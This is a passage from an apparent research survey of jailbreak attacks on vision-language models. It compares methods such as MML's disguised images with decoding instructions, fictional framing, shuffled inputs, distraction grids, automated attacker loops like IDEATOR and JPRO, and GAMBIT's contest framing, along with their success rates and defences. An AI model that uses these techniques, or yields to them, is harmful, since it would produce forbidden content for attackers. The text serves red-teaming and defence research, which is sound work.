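The middle columns of the table are a text-only control. Typing the steps along with the request raised Gemini's rate from 2% to 36%, so the steps alone have an effect. Drawing them raised it much further. A single chart is the fairest comparison, because a typed request gets no second or third layout. With one chart, the picture added 40 percentage points on Gemini 1.5, 60 on LLaVA-NeXT, 62 on InternVL-2.5 and 84 on Qwen2-VL.

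The result is good evidence that moving content from typed text into an image made these four models less likely to refuse. The evidence for the other three is thin, because a vertical chart added four successful requests on GPT-4o, four on GPT-4o mini and none on Claude.

The comparison does not show which property of the picture is responsible. Unlike typed steps, a flowchart is an image, but it also has boxes and arrows. Testing a picture of the steps as a plain list would help to separate the two. FigStep is a rough substitute, since its picture contains a request and an empty list. It succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 1.5 and never on InternVL-2.5, while vertical flowcharts with only one step filled in succeeded 70% and 62% of the time, respectively. The diagram, the filled-in step or the messages sent with the pictures may explain the difference.

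### How much the flowchart already gives away

A sceptic can object that a chart of how to do something forbidden is itself harmful, and that the attacker must have it before asking the model anything. If the answer only repeats the boxes in full sentences, the attacker learns nothing. In the lemonade example, someone whose chart already says to squeeze lemons, dissolve sugar and add water gains little from a paragraph repeating those steps.

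The scoring does not rule this out, because GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a jailbreak without measuring how much it added to the chart. A better measure would count only the content that was missing from the picture. Asking the attacker's own generator to expand on its steps would also help. The generator already complies with forbidden requests, so the attacker gains from a larger model only the information the generator lacks.

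The best evidence that the models were not just repeating the chart comes from an experiment with shorter charts. When the charts contained one step instead of the full list, attacks succeeded on at least one of the three layouts 86% of the time on Gemini 1.5 and 88% on Qwen2-VL, close to the 94% and 90% for full charts. If the models had only been repeating the chart, removing nearly all its content should have left much less for the judge to flag as harmful. On GPT-4o, however, the rate fell from 30% to 14%, so the supplied steps did help there.

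These results are evidence that several models failed to refuse, which is what a jailbreak test is meant to find. They are much weaker evidence of how useful the answers were. FigStep and the typed requests avoid this problem because they give the model a question and none of the answer.

### MML: a disguised picture and instructions for restoring it

FC-Attack leaves the forbidden words legible. In the paper's tests, adding a safety instruction to the input blocked most of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Unlike FC-Attack, Wang and colleagues' Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) attack hides the forbidden words.

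It starts from a FigStep picture and applies a reversible disguise. Wang and colleagues tested four disguises in their main experiments. Two change the picture's geometry, one replaces revealing words with harmless ones, and one writes the text in a standard computer encoding. The typed part of the message explains how to reverse the disguise and asks the model to work through the reversal before it answers. For example, if the picture showed the lemonade request with its letters shifted, the typed text would explain how to shift them back.

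This splits the request between the image and the typed text. A filter that checks only the image finds a harmless phrase or a meaningless string, while one that checks only the text finds a decoding exercise. The request appears as a complete sentence only after the model has combined the two, and by then the model has already begun to comply. The attack exploits both weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe, because the disguise is unlike most safety training examples and the instructions encourage the model to finish what it has begun.

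The split is not complete, because the full attack includes a typed hint that contains the original words in a different order. The model checks its restored sentence against this hint. A simple word filter on the typed text might therefore still find "lemonade", but it would not find the sentence that states what the user wants. The restored request also appears in the model's answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a check on outputs could catch the attack.

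MML's last component replaces the neutral wording of earlier attacks by presenting the task as part of a fictional work in which a harmful answer would be in character. This gives the model a reason to answer fully where it might otherwise have added warnings.

Wang and colleagues judged answers fairly strictly. An answer that contained typical refusal words scored zero. GPT-4o mini graded the rest from 1 to 5 for how fully they carried out the request, and only a 5 counted as a success. The researchers appear to have allowed five attempts per question. The table gives the results on FigStep's 500 questions.

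| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench attack | MML, least effective disguise | MML, most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 27.2% | 96.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.0% | 32.2% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 92.6% | 62.0% | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.6% | 19.4% | 22.4% | 69.4% |

The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On GPT-4o, the best disguise reached 99% on both the MM-SafetyBench questions and the HADES requests, where the older attacks had reached 25% and 4% respectively. The gain on Qwen-VL-Max was small on FigStep's questions because the FigStep attack already worked well against that model.

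Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most informative case because its results depend heavily on the disguise. The computer encoding worked on 22% of the questions and the better of the two geometric changes on 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained Claude specifically against attacks that use this encoding. If so, the training worked against the encoding but did not carry over to other disguises, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Claude may instead have been worse at decoding the text, although GPT-4o decoded it well enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time.

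### Disguise or story?

To find out which component made MML work, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack and ran the rest on GPT-4o, using one of the geometric disguises.

| What the attack contained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FigStep | 34.0% |
| Disguise | 75.2% |
| Disguise and hint | 79.8% |
| Fictional frame, no disguise | 89.8% |
| Disguise and fictional frame | 96.2% |
| Disguise, hint and fictional frame | 97.6% |

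The attack takes its name from the disguise, but the fictional frame raised the success rate more on its own. With that frame, a fully legible picture succeeded on almost 90% of the questions. The disguise added 41 percentage points to the success rate of plain FigStep, but only 6 when the fictional frame was already in place.

This also changes what FigStep's decline means. GPT-4o had apparently learned to refuse forbidden words in a picture, or to answer them blandly, when they came with FigStep's neutral request, but not under all circumstances. In 2023, too, FigStep's picture had been of little use without the right typed text.

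The two parts seem to work differently. With the disguise alone, outright refusals were still fairly common. The fictional frame turned half-hearted answers, which the judge had given a 3 or a 4, into full ones. Without the fictional frame, the hint slightly raised the success rate, even though the share of requests that the model restored exactly fell from 64% to 60%. Wang and colleagues checked the failed restorations by hand and found that most had trivial errors, such as a missing full stop or a plural for a singular. The model had still recovered the meaning in those cases, and the attack didn't need an exact restoration.

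The disguise probably matters more when the prompt includes a safety instruction. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction telling GPT-4o to inspect the image for harmful content. FigStep's success rate fell from 31% to between 11% and 15%, depending on where the instruction was placed. MML with a geometric disguise fell from 98% to between 38% and 59%, while the version with substituted words stayed between 80% and 88%. A plausible reason is that a model can often read geometrically altered text when told to look for it, whereas the substituted words contain nothing suspicious. A test of the story alone under the same instruction would have shown how much of this resistance comes from the disguise.

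None of these comparisons measures how much the image contributes. Measuring that would require giving the model the disguised sentence as typed text, with the same instructions and story. Encoded requests and fictional framing had both worked on text-only models since 2023, so MML might do nearly as well without an image.

### Scrambled words and crowded pictures

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, found that models can often understand a request whose parts are out of order but are less likely to refuse it. Their SI-Attack shuffles the words of the text and the pieces of the picture, then has ChatGPT-3.5 grade how harmful the answer is. If the grade is too low, it shuffles again, up to ten times. On the MM-SafetyBench questions, this raised success from 21% to 69% on GPT-4o and from 8% to 47% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.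 Much of the gain comes from the repeated tries. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, unshuffled requests succeeded 13% of the time, a single random shuffle 29% and the full procedure 80%. Each new shuffle is random and doesn't build on earlier results, so the procedure is repeated sampling rather than optimisation, as Zhao and colleagues call it. The same judge both stops the search and decides the final score, so any answer it wrongly grades as harmful counts as a success. Shuffling the text mattered more than shuffling the picture, with success rates of 67% for text alone and 35% for the picture alone.

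*Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CS-DJ, an attack that hides a forbidden request among unrelated photographs. The attack uses a small language model to split the request into several narrower questions, turns each into a picture of text, and arranges these in a grid with the photographs. An algorithm picks photographs whose CLIP features differ as much as possible from the request and from one another. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 42% of single runs, and 66% of requests succeeded in at least one of six runs. The figures for HADES on the same requests were 6% and 10%. Yang and colleagues then added the parts of the attack one at a time. The whole request in a picture succeeded 3% of the time, and the split request 19%. Adding the photographs raised this to 44%, compared with 20% for random noise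 in their place and 25% for one photograph repeated throughout.

Yang and colleagues conclude that complex pictures overload a model and weaken its defences. The failure of the noise pictures shows that the content of the grid has to be varied, but overload is only one possible explanation. Varied photographs might also make the message look more like an ordinary task with many images, which the typed text encourages by saying that the photographs may be useful. Removing that remark lowered the success rate by 4 points, and removing the role that the text assigns to the model lowered it by another 8. Their proposed measure of distraction, based on distances between CLIP features, followed the success rate only when they varied one aspect of the photographs at a time.

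Their result also seems to contradict *MM-SafetyBench*, which found that a picture related to the request made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer, while an unrelated one left its refusals largely intact. On GPT-4o, by contrast, unrelated photographs worked better than similar ones, by 44% to 33%. The attacks differ too much to compare directly, but a related picture may help a weak model understand an incomplete request, while helping a stronger one recognize what the request is about and refuse it.

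### One step away from the request

These attacks vary, but they all leave the model little to work out. In MM-SafetyBench and HADES, the model puts the phrase from the picture back into the typed question. In the flowchart attacks it reads a flowchart, in MML it undoes a disguise using a rule given in the message, and in SI-Attack it puts scrambled words back in order. CS-DJ fits this pattern least well, because its narrower questions don't have to add up to the original sentence, but the model can still read each one directly. In *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe earlier attacks as a "fixed, one-step fusion of text and image". The description is fair, although they were promoting a more elaborate attack of their own.

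In this report, FC-Attack and CS-DJ count as structural attacks, and MML and SI-Attack as encoded-input attacks. In both kinds, a mechanical procedure can recover most of the request from the message. A defender who knows the procedure can run it first and check the result as ordinary text. A developer can also add the disguise to safety training, as Anthropic may have done with the computer encoding. Yan and colleagues also argue that an obviously engineered combination of text and image is itself a sign of bad intent, which a model can learn to recognise before it decodes anything.

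New disguises are very easy to make, which is a problem for defenders. With most of their methods, Wang and colleagues needed less than four seconds on a laptop to disguise 500 pictures. A fifth disguise they added, a simple shift of letters, worked on 99% of the questions with GPT-4o and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues tried ten other changes to the text and the picture, such as deleting words or blurring pixels, and all of them made the answers more harmful on average, though none as much as shuffling. Training against one disguise at a time could therefore take a long while. Attackers also developed disguises one at a time, since a researcher had to think of each one and then applied it in the same way to every request.

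## 2024 to 2026: models that write the attacks themselves

FigStep, MML and most other attacks from 2023 to early 2025 are fixed templates. In a search, the attacker keeps only the goal fixed and uses the target's answer to each attempt to choose the next one. SI-Attack differs from a search because it reshuffles at random.

PAIR, a text-only method from 2023, used one language model to write jailbreak prompts for another. Wang, Li and colleagues extended this idea to images in *IDEATOR* (2024), which appeared at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025.

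### The IDEATOR loop

IDEATOR uses three models: an attacker, an image generator and a target. The attacker is itself a VLM, so it can look at pictures as well as write. In the first round it receives only the goal, and it produces a typed message and a description of a picture. The image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, draws the picture, and the target receives picture and message together. From the second round on, the attacker also sees the last picture and the target's answer to it. In symbols, round *n* is

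(aₙ, tₙ, dₙ) = A(xₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁), xₙ = G(dₙ), rₙ = M(xₙ, tₙ).

Here A is the attacker, G is the image generator and M is the target. The attacker writes an analysis a of what went wrong, a new message t and a new description d. The generator turns d into the picture x, and r is the target's answer.

Under the lemonade rule, the attacker might start with a drawing of a market stall and ask what the stallholder is making. If the target refuses, the attacker reads the refusal, guesses what revealed the request's purpose, and proposes another scene.

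Each attempt is single-turn because the target receives nothing from earlier rounds, although Wang and colleagues call the attack multi-turn. The attacking model needs no gradients or special training, but it must not refuse to write the attacks. Wang and colleagues chose MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B because Vicuna refuses such work less often than Llama models do. The same model was also the main target.

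### Breadth and depth

The attacker can extend its search in depth, by refining one line of attack over more rounds, or in breadth, by starting more separate lines from scratch. Wang and colleagues varied both on 100 requests from AdvBench and checked the answers by hand, counting only those that were relevant and actionable.

| Rounds per line | 1 line | 3 lines | 5 lines | 7 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
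| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

The main result is a 94% success rate when the attacker has up to 21 attempts at each request. Successful attacks took 5.34 queries on average. The success rate matched that of the best white-box attack in the comparison, which alters both the picture and the text, and beat the method of Qi and colleagues (68%) and the MM-SafetyBench attack (66%). The white-box attacks used universal inputs, so they did not get 21 new attempts at each request.

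MiniGPT-4 also answered 35% of these requests without an attack. The attacker's first attempt raised this by only ten percentage points, and the rest of the gain came from retries.

It is less clear whether seeing the target's answers helped the attacker much. Refining one attack over three rounds succeeded on 68% of requests, and three fresh starts succeeded on 64%, a difference of four requests. Seven fresh starts reached 85%, while nine attempts, made by refining three attacks over three rounds each, reached only 80%. On this weak target, starting over worked about as well as refining. A run in which the attacker never saw the answers would show how much the feedback helps.

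The supplement to *IDEATOR* estimates the combined success rate of several kinds of attack with the best-of-*k* formula, assuming that they succeed independently. The results in the table cast doubt on that assumption. If first attempts were independent and each had a 45% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed on more than 98% of requests. The measured figure was 85%, and every approach the attacker tried failed on the rest.

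### Why the attacks vary, and why they transfer

A template fixes the wording and usually the look of the picture, while a model that starts each line of attack from scratch can use lettering in one, role-play in another and an emotional appeal in a third. Wang and colleagues attribute this variety to the attacker model's broad pretraining and its instructions. They illustrate it with examples, and later work measured the variety of attacks produced by other search methods.

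*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) scored the diversity of each method's pictures by how much their CLIP features differ, with 0 meaning identical pictures. FigStep and MML both scored about 0.08, and TreeTeaming's own search scored 0.64. FigStep and MML scored zero for text diversity because their typed text never changes. CLIP features mostly reflect what a picture shows, so a method could score well by using a single trick in many different scenes.

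Varying the attack matters most against a defence that expects a particular kind of picture. Wang and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA with a prompt shield designed to stop structural attacks. The shield cut FigStep's success rate from 44% to 6%, but IDEATOR's only from 82% to 73%.

Wang and colleagues made the image-text pairs for MiniGPT-4 and gave them unchanged to other models, so the 82% is a transfer result. Compared with plain requests, the pairs raised the success rate from 7% to 82% on LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat, from 12% to 88% on InstructBLIP, and from 16% to 75% on Meta's Chameleon, which has a quite different architecture. The MM-SafetyBench attack succeeded between 22% and 46% of the time on the same three models. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer with altered pixels, which exploit numerical quirks of one network. IDEATOR's pairs transfer better because they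 combine a scene that any competent VLM can recognise with a message in ordinary English.

The typed half of each pair succeeded on 86% of requests when sent alone, and the picture half on 85%. Sent together, they succeeded on 94% and needed fewer queries. Typed text was refused more often on crime, while pictures did worse on hate speech and self-harm. These results suggest that adding the picture raised the text's success rate by at most eight points, though this isn't a full text-only control because nobody put the content of the pictures into words.

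### A benchmark made from successful attacks

Because the pairs also work on other models, Wang and colleagues could collect them into a test, VLJailbreakBench, with 3,654 pairs of picture and text covering 916 forbidden requests in 12 subject areas. MiniGPT-4 wrote the base set, one pair for each request, to attack LLaVA-1.5. A much stronger attacker, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety settings turned off, wrote the 2,738 pairs in the challenge set to attack GPT-4o mini. For both sets, the researchers used the target's answers to select pairs that had worked.

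They then ran 11 models on the benchmark, using the February 2025 versions of the commercial ones. These are the success rates for the commercial models.

| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% | 19.7% |

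Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted nearly all the attacks in the base set, but about one in five in the challenge set succeeded. Testing it only on the base set would have overstated its robustness. The two sets differ in both attacker and original target, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase in successful attacks comes from the stronger attacker.

Wang and colleagues say GPT-4o mini's score should be given less weight because it was the target model when the challenge pairs were made. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped refine the challenge pairs, was itself tested, and judged every model's answers, including its own.

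*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes a January 2026 rerun of the challenge set with a different judge. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 98.5% of the pairs, Gemini 3 Pro to 61.6%, Qwen3-VL to 60.6% and Grok 4.1 Fast to 45.7%. The attacks, written against a small 2024 model, still worked more than a third of the time on three of the four models.

GPT-5.2's high score on a list of old attacks does not show that it can resist new ones written for it. The researchers did not run a live search for image attacks because they considered it too slow and unstable. They thought it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to withstand one, but their text-only tests suggest otherwise. They tried 30 attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 on only 6 requests. Fixed templates mostly failed, but attacks that adapted over several turns kept working.

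### More agents, longer conversations

*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among four agents, models with separate jobs. A planner chooses several directions for the attack, and an attacker writes the message and describes the picture. A modifier compares the finished picture with the plan and has errors corrected. A verifier scores the target's answer for harm and relevance and advises on the next turn. With GPT-4.1 writing the attacks, JPRO succeeded against GPT-4o 61% of the time on 2,000 forbidden questions, compared with 51% for IDEATOR.

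Most of JPRO's 61% success rate again came from repeated attempts. With one direction and one turn, it succeeded on 6.5% of the questions. Reaching 61% took five directions with up to seven turns in each. Unlike with IDEATOR, following up worked better than starting over. Seven turns in one direction reached 22.5%, while seven directions with one turn each reached 14.8%. This could be because GPT-4o is a much harder target than MiniGPT-4, or because JPRO continues a conversation where IDEATOR opens a new one. Without the verifier's guidance, the full search still reached 50%, so the feedback added about 11 points.

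GPT-4o was the target, the verifier and the final judge in these runs, so its grading errors can inflate the success rate, as with SI-Attack.

Conversation can help an attacker even without a search. Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, used a fixed three-turn script with existing images from MM-SafetyBench. The script opens harmlessly, moves to a hypothetical scenario and then makes the request. By the third turn, it had succeeded on 77% of requests with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are higher than JPRO's, but Das and colleagues used a looser standard for success. They accepted a harm score of 4 out of 5 from either of two judges, while Zhou and colleagues required a 5 for JPRO.

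Single-turn results are a poor guide to how a model handles attacks over a longer conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares the two for 15 models in its report *proprietary problems*. When attackers had several turns, the success rate of attacks rose from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite.

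In TreeTeaming, a language model proposes whole attack strategies, groups them by their underlying idea, and decides whether to improve one that works or look for a new one. It succeeded against GPT-4o on 87.6% of FigStep's 500 questions and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 61.6%. When Li and colleagues replaced the groups with a plain list, its success rate against GPT-4o fell to 71.8%, apparently because new proposals differed less from old ones. The evidence that the search finds truly new strategies is weaker. Its 15 strategies against GPT-4o were only slightly more spread out than a collection of published ones (0.275 versus 0.263 on the paper's distance measure), and when the comparison used five strategies, the published ones were more spread out.

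The most recent of these searches recombines known jailbreak techniques. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that it had an average success rate of 95% on five models.

### Whose reasoning?

Researchers in this field use "reasoning" for two different things, and paper titles don't always make clear which is meant. *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning* (Noheria and Yao, 2026) describes a loop that predicts whether a request would be blocked, works out why, and rewrites it, up to five times. A similar loop finds the parts of a picture that look unsafe and blurs or recolours them. All this reasoning happens on the attacker's side, before the target, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives its final answer to a request it can read directly.

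On the harmful half of one dataset, success rose from 10.6% to 52.1%. Most of the gain came from rewriting the text, which reached 49.8% alone, while changing only the picture reached 14.0%. The scoring is also weak. A model rates how safe and how unsafe each answer is, and the answer counts as unsafe unless its safe rating is clearly higher. The rate also rose from 6% to 33% on questions that Noheria and Yao included as a control. Rewriting may also turn a request into a milder question, and an answer to that question should not count as a success, as in the earlier lemon cake example.

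MML disguises a request and relies on the target model to restore it, so this kind of attack needs a capable target. In Li and colleagues' tests, MML succeeded 97.8% of the time on GPT-4o but never on LLaVA-1.5 or DeepSeek-VL, which could not undo the disguise. TreeTeaming succeeded on at least 98% of requests with both of those weak models.

When the attacker does the reasoning, using a stronger model as the attacker can raise the success rate, but the gain varies by target. When Li and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that carries out the strategies, the success rate rose from 76% to 90% on the largest Qwen3-VL, but only from 61.6% to 63.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

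This distinction matters for defence because Wei and colleagues' warning that more capable models can follow more disguises applies only when the target does the reasoning. Greater capability doesn't make a model more vulnerable in this way to a request that the attacker has already rephrased in plain words. An attack can also use both kinds of reasoning, as in COMET, where auxiliary models construct a request that the target must piece together.

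### Fresh tests, and fewer skills needed

The case for publishing such searches is that fixed tests become less useful over time. In Li and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded on 3.4% of its own questions with GPT-4o and on none with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a developer who relied on it would learn very little. A search produces new cases for each new model, in the subject areas the developer chooses, and the developer can use the successful ones in safety training.

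The same software is available to everyone else. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single graphics processor with openly available models, and they released their code. Zhou and colleagues found that JPRO still worked when an open Qwen model replaced GPT-4.1, though its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 59%.

Automated search makes the skill of inventing an attack unnecessary. Anyone could already use FigStep, since it only requires putting a sentence in a picture. But once a developer had blocked a template, people who lacked the skill to invent another had to wait for a researcher to publish one. With a search, they no longer have to wait. A search can also supply the next template. Li and colleagues noticed that many of their successful strategies drew the target's attention to something harmless. When they added such a distraction to FigStep by hand,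 its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3% to 88%.

Attackers still face some limits. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacking model must be both capable and weakly aligned, and that these qualities are in tension. A search also produces failed attempts that the operator of a commercial service could notice, whereas a developer testing a model before release can run thousands without that risk. Knowing which tactics a search uses also helps defenders. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-based checkers a description of JPRO's four main tactics, JPRO's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%.

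On balance, the defensive use seems to matter more, provided that developers rerun the search on each new model. Recent results suggest that some developers still have a lot to do. *aiXamine* (2026) includes a text-only test against PAIR, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, and Gemini 3 scored 20. Four open Qwen3.5 models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, scored 97 or 98.

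## 2025 to early 2026: requests the model must piece together

Cross-modal reasoning attacks combine a picture and text that are forbidden only together. They require the target model to infer more than most automated searches do. In the earlier example of the photograph of lemons, sugar and water, the model can refuse only after it has worked out which drink the user means.

The same problem arises without an attacker. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together, and treats detecting such pairs as a problem of reasoning across the two. A model that can't make the connection misses the harm, but it also can't carry out a request that depends on that connection, so these attacks work only on models that make it and then fail to refuse.

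### Dividing a request in two

In *Heuristic-Induced Multimodal Risk Distribution Jailbreak Attack for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2024) presented HIMRD, an early attack of this kind. A helper model splits the forbidden request into two parts. One part is written in a picture, next to a related illustration, and the other stays in the typed text, with a gap where the missing words belong. For the lemonade recipe, the picture would contain the word "lemonade" and the text would ask how to make whatever the picture names. HIMRD then revises the text until the target model restores the whole request, and revises it again until the model agrees to answer, with up to five rounds for each stage.

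HIMRD is a borderline member of this family because the model only has to fill a gap, a single mechanical step much like the one in MM-SafetyBench. Ma and colleagues added a way to split the request so that neither half would be objectionable on its own. To test this, they sent the halves separately to GLM-4V-9B, an open model. It refused none of the typed halves and only 0.2% of the pictures, but it refused 30% of FigStep's pictures and 20% of MM-SafetyBench's. The halves can still contain alarming words, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so a stricter model or a word filter might reject some of them.

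The full HIMRD attack was tested on 350 of FigStep's questions, leaving out the three topics on expert advice. Across seven open models, HIMRD succeeded 91% of the time on average and FigStep 64%. On three commercial models, tested with only 70 questions, HIMRD averaged 68%. It reached 96% on Qwen-VL-Max, 44% on GPT-4o and 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it beat FigStep by three questions. FigStep averaged 48% on the same three models, although the paper's table swaps the averages for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

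Dividing the request contributed more to HIMRD's success than searching for better wording. With the initial wording, HIMRD succeeded on 63% of questions with LLaVA-1.5 and 86% with GLM-4V-9B, and the full search raised these rates to 82% and 94%. In a plot of GLM-4V-9B's internal vectors, the bare halves lay near harmless requests, while the finished attacks lay near forbidden ones. This suggests that the model represented the restored request much as it represents other forbidden requests but still answered it.

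Later tests were much less favourable to HIMRD. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) compared it with older attacks on newer commercial models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, did what the user asked and was reasonably detailed.

| Model | FigStep | HIMRD | MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 30.6% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
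| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.9% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 24.3% | 33.1% | 28.3% |

MML did better on four of the five models, although it disguises the whole request and includes instructions for restoring it. MML also uses its fictional frame, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the request. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that dividing a request between picture and text is enough to defeat a well-defended model.

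### Covering part of the picture

The attack in *VisCRA* (Sima, Cong and colleagues, 2025) makes the target infer a hidden part of a picture. It starts from a HADES picture, which combines an illustration with lettering. A helper model finds the region of the illustration that matters most to the request, using its attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the picture influences its output. The attacker covers that region with a patch, then asks the target in typed text to work out what is probably behind it and to carry out the request using that guess and the rest of the picture. In the harmless example, the patch would cover the glass in a picture of a lemonade stall.

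Sima and colleagues had found that asking a model to reason step by step about a HADES picture made it more likely to comply. Sometimes, though, the model described the harmful scene in detail and then refused, apparently because of its own description. The design therefore covers the most revealing region of the picture to keep the early part of the answer mild.

On the 750 HADES requests, VisCRA raised the success rate from 10% to 57% on GPT-4o, from 31% to 66% on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and from 40% to 66% on Alibaba's QvQ-Max. On OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 0.4% to 12%. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta.

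Much of VisCRA's gain over the original HADES attack remains even when the patch is placed at random. For self-harm requests to GPT-4o, HADES succeeded 7% of the time, VisCRA with a randomly placed patch 38%, and VisCRA with the chosen patch 53%. On LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model, a patch without the new instructions raised the success rate from 19% to 30%, a general instruction to reason step by step raised it to 41%, and the full attack raised it to 69%.

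The patch also covers only the illustration. Sima and colleagues left the lettering visible, and in HADES the lettering carries the key phrase of the request, so the target can recover the request without correctly guessing what the patch hides. VisCRA uses the model's reasoning mainly to control the order in which the answer unfolds. It is therefore weak evidence about requests whose meaning depends on an inference.

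Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) retested VisCRA and HIMRD on the HADES requests for *MIDAS*, a paper presenting a rival attack, and found lower success rates than originally reported. VisCRA succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4o, 12% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8% on GPT-5-Chat. HIMRD succeeded 40% of the time on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9% on GPT-5-Chat. The judging differed from the original tests, and researchers may take less care with a rival's attack than with their own. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for HIMRD's lower rates, because Xiaojun Jia is an author of both the HIMRD and *MIDAS* papers.

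### GAMBIT: a puzzle inside a contest

In *GAMBIT*, released in January 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue that attacks that make the visual task harder leave the model "a passive solver", with no reason of its own to finish. They also claim that earlier attacks do worse on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, than on models that answer directly. They instead give the model a goal that it can reach only by answering.

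GAMBIT has three parts. The first cuts a HADES picture into pieces and shuffles them, and can also replace the key word of the typed request with a blank. The second presents the task as a contest in which the model is behind a rival and would lose by refusing, which is a clear case of competing objectives. If the model still refuses, the third has a helper model revise the role, situation and tone up to five times.

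GAMBIT succeeded on 92.13% of the HADES requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 91.20% against QvQ-Max and 85.87% against GPT-4o, but 31.33% against o4-mini. A request counted as a success if Llama Guard 3 judged the answer harmful in any of five runs.

The comparison with VisCRA, which scored 57% on GPT-4o, makes GAMBIT look better than it should. The VisCRA figures are identical to those published by Sima and colleagues, whose formula counts one result per input. The results listed for Gemini 2.5 Flash also belong to a different model. They match, subject by subject, those that Sima and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

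An experiment on GPT-4o added the parts one at a time for two subjects.

| What the attack contained | Self-harm | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled picture | 40.7% | 14.7% |
| Shuffled picture and contest | 69.3% | 37.3% |
| Shuffled picture, contest and revisions | 88.0% | 64.7% |

Hu and colleagues' figures show that the three parts contributed about equally when averaged over the two subjects, although they say that the contest brought the largest single gain. The shuffled picture added most for self-harm, and the revisions added most for animals. Each part's gain also depends on the order in which the parts are added. With the contest and the revisions in place, the attack already succeeded with an intact picture on 73% of the requests about self-harm and 40% of those about animals, so shuffling added 15 and 25 points.

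The contest has an effect beyond adding text around the puzzle. When Hu and colleagues replaced the contest with well-known jailbreak prompts written for text-only chatbots, the success rate on self-harm requests fell to between 8% and 19%, well below the 41% for the puzzle with a plain question. Those prompts had circulated for years, and GPT-4o had probably learned to treat them as a sign of a harmful request.

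### Does a harder puzzle use up the model's caution?

Hu and colleagues explain their results with a budget. Suppose a model has a fixed amount of processing, R_total, and a task x takes up R_task(x) of it. Whatever is left can go to checking whether the request is safe, and the probability of a safe response is

P(safe | x) = σ(R_total − R_task(x) − τ).

Here τ is the amount a proper check requires, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. As the task gets harder, the remainder shrinks and the model becomes less likely to refuse.

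Hu and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual model and did not measure any of its terms. It predicts that extra work should make the model less safe, as long as the model can still solve the puzzle. But in one of their experiments, replacing the key word with a blank gave the model more to work out and lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o, from 88% to 75% for self-harm and from 65% to 42% for animals. Cutting the picture into smaller pieces raised success for some subjects and lowered it for others. They suggest that too much difficulty stops the model from following the request at all. That is plausible, but it means the budget theory can fit either result.

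GAMBIT's main results may also come from prompts that left the key word visible instead of replacing it with a blank. On GPT-4o, the main results for these two subjects, 88.00% and 64.67%, are identical to those of the version without a blank. If the main runs used that version, the model had to reassemble a picture but did not have to infer what the user was asking about.

### Are reasoning models easier to jailbreak?

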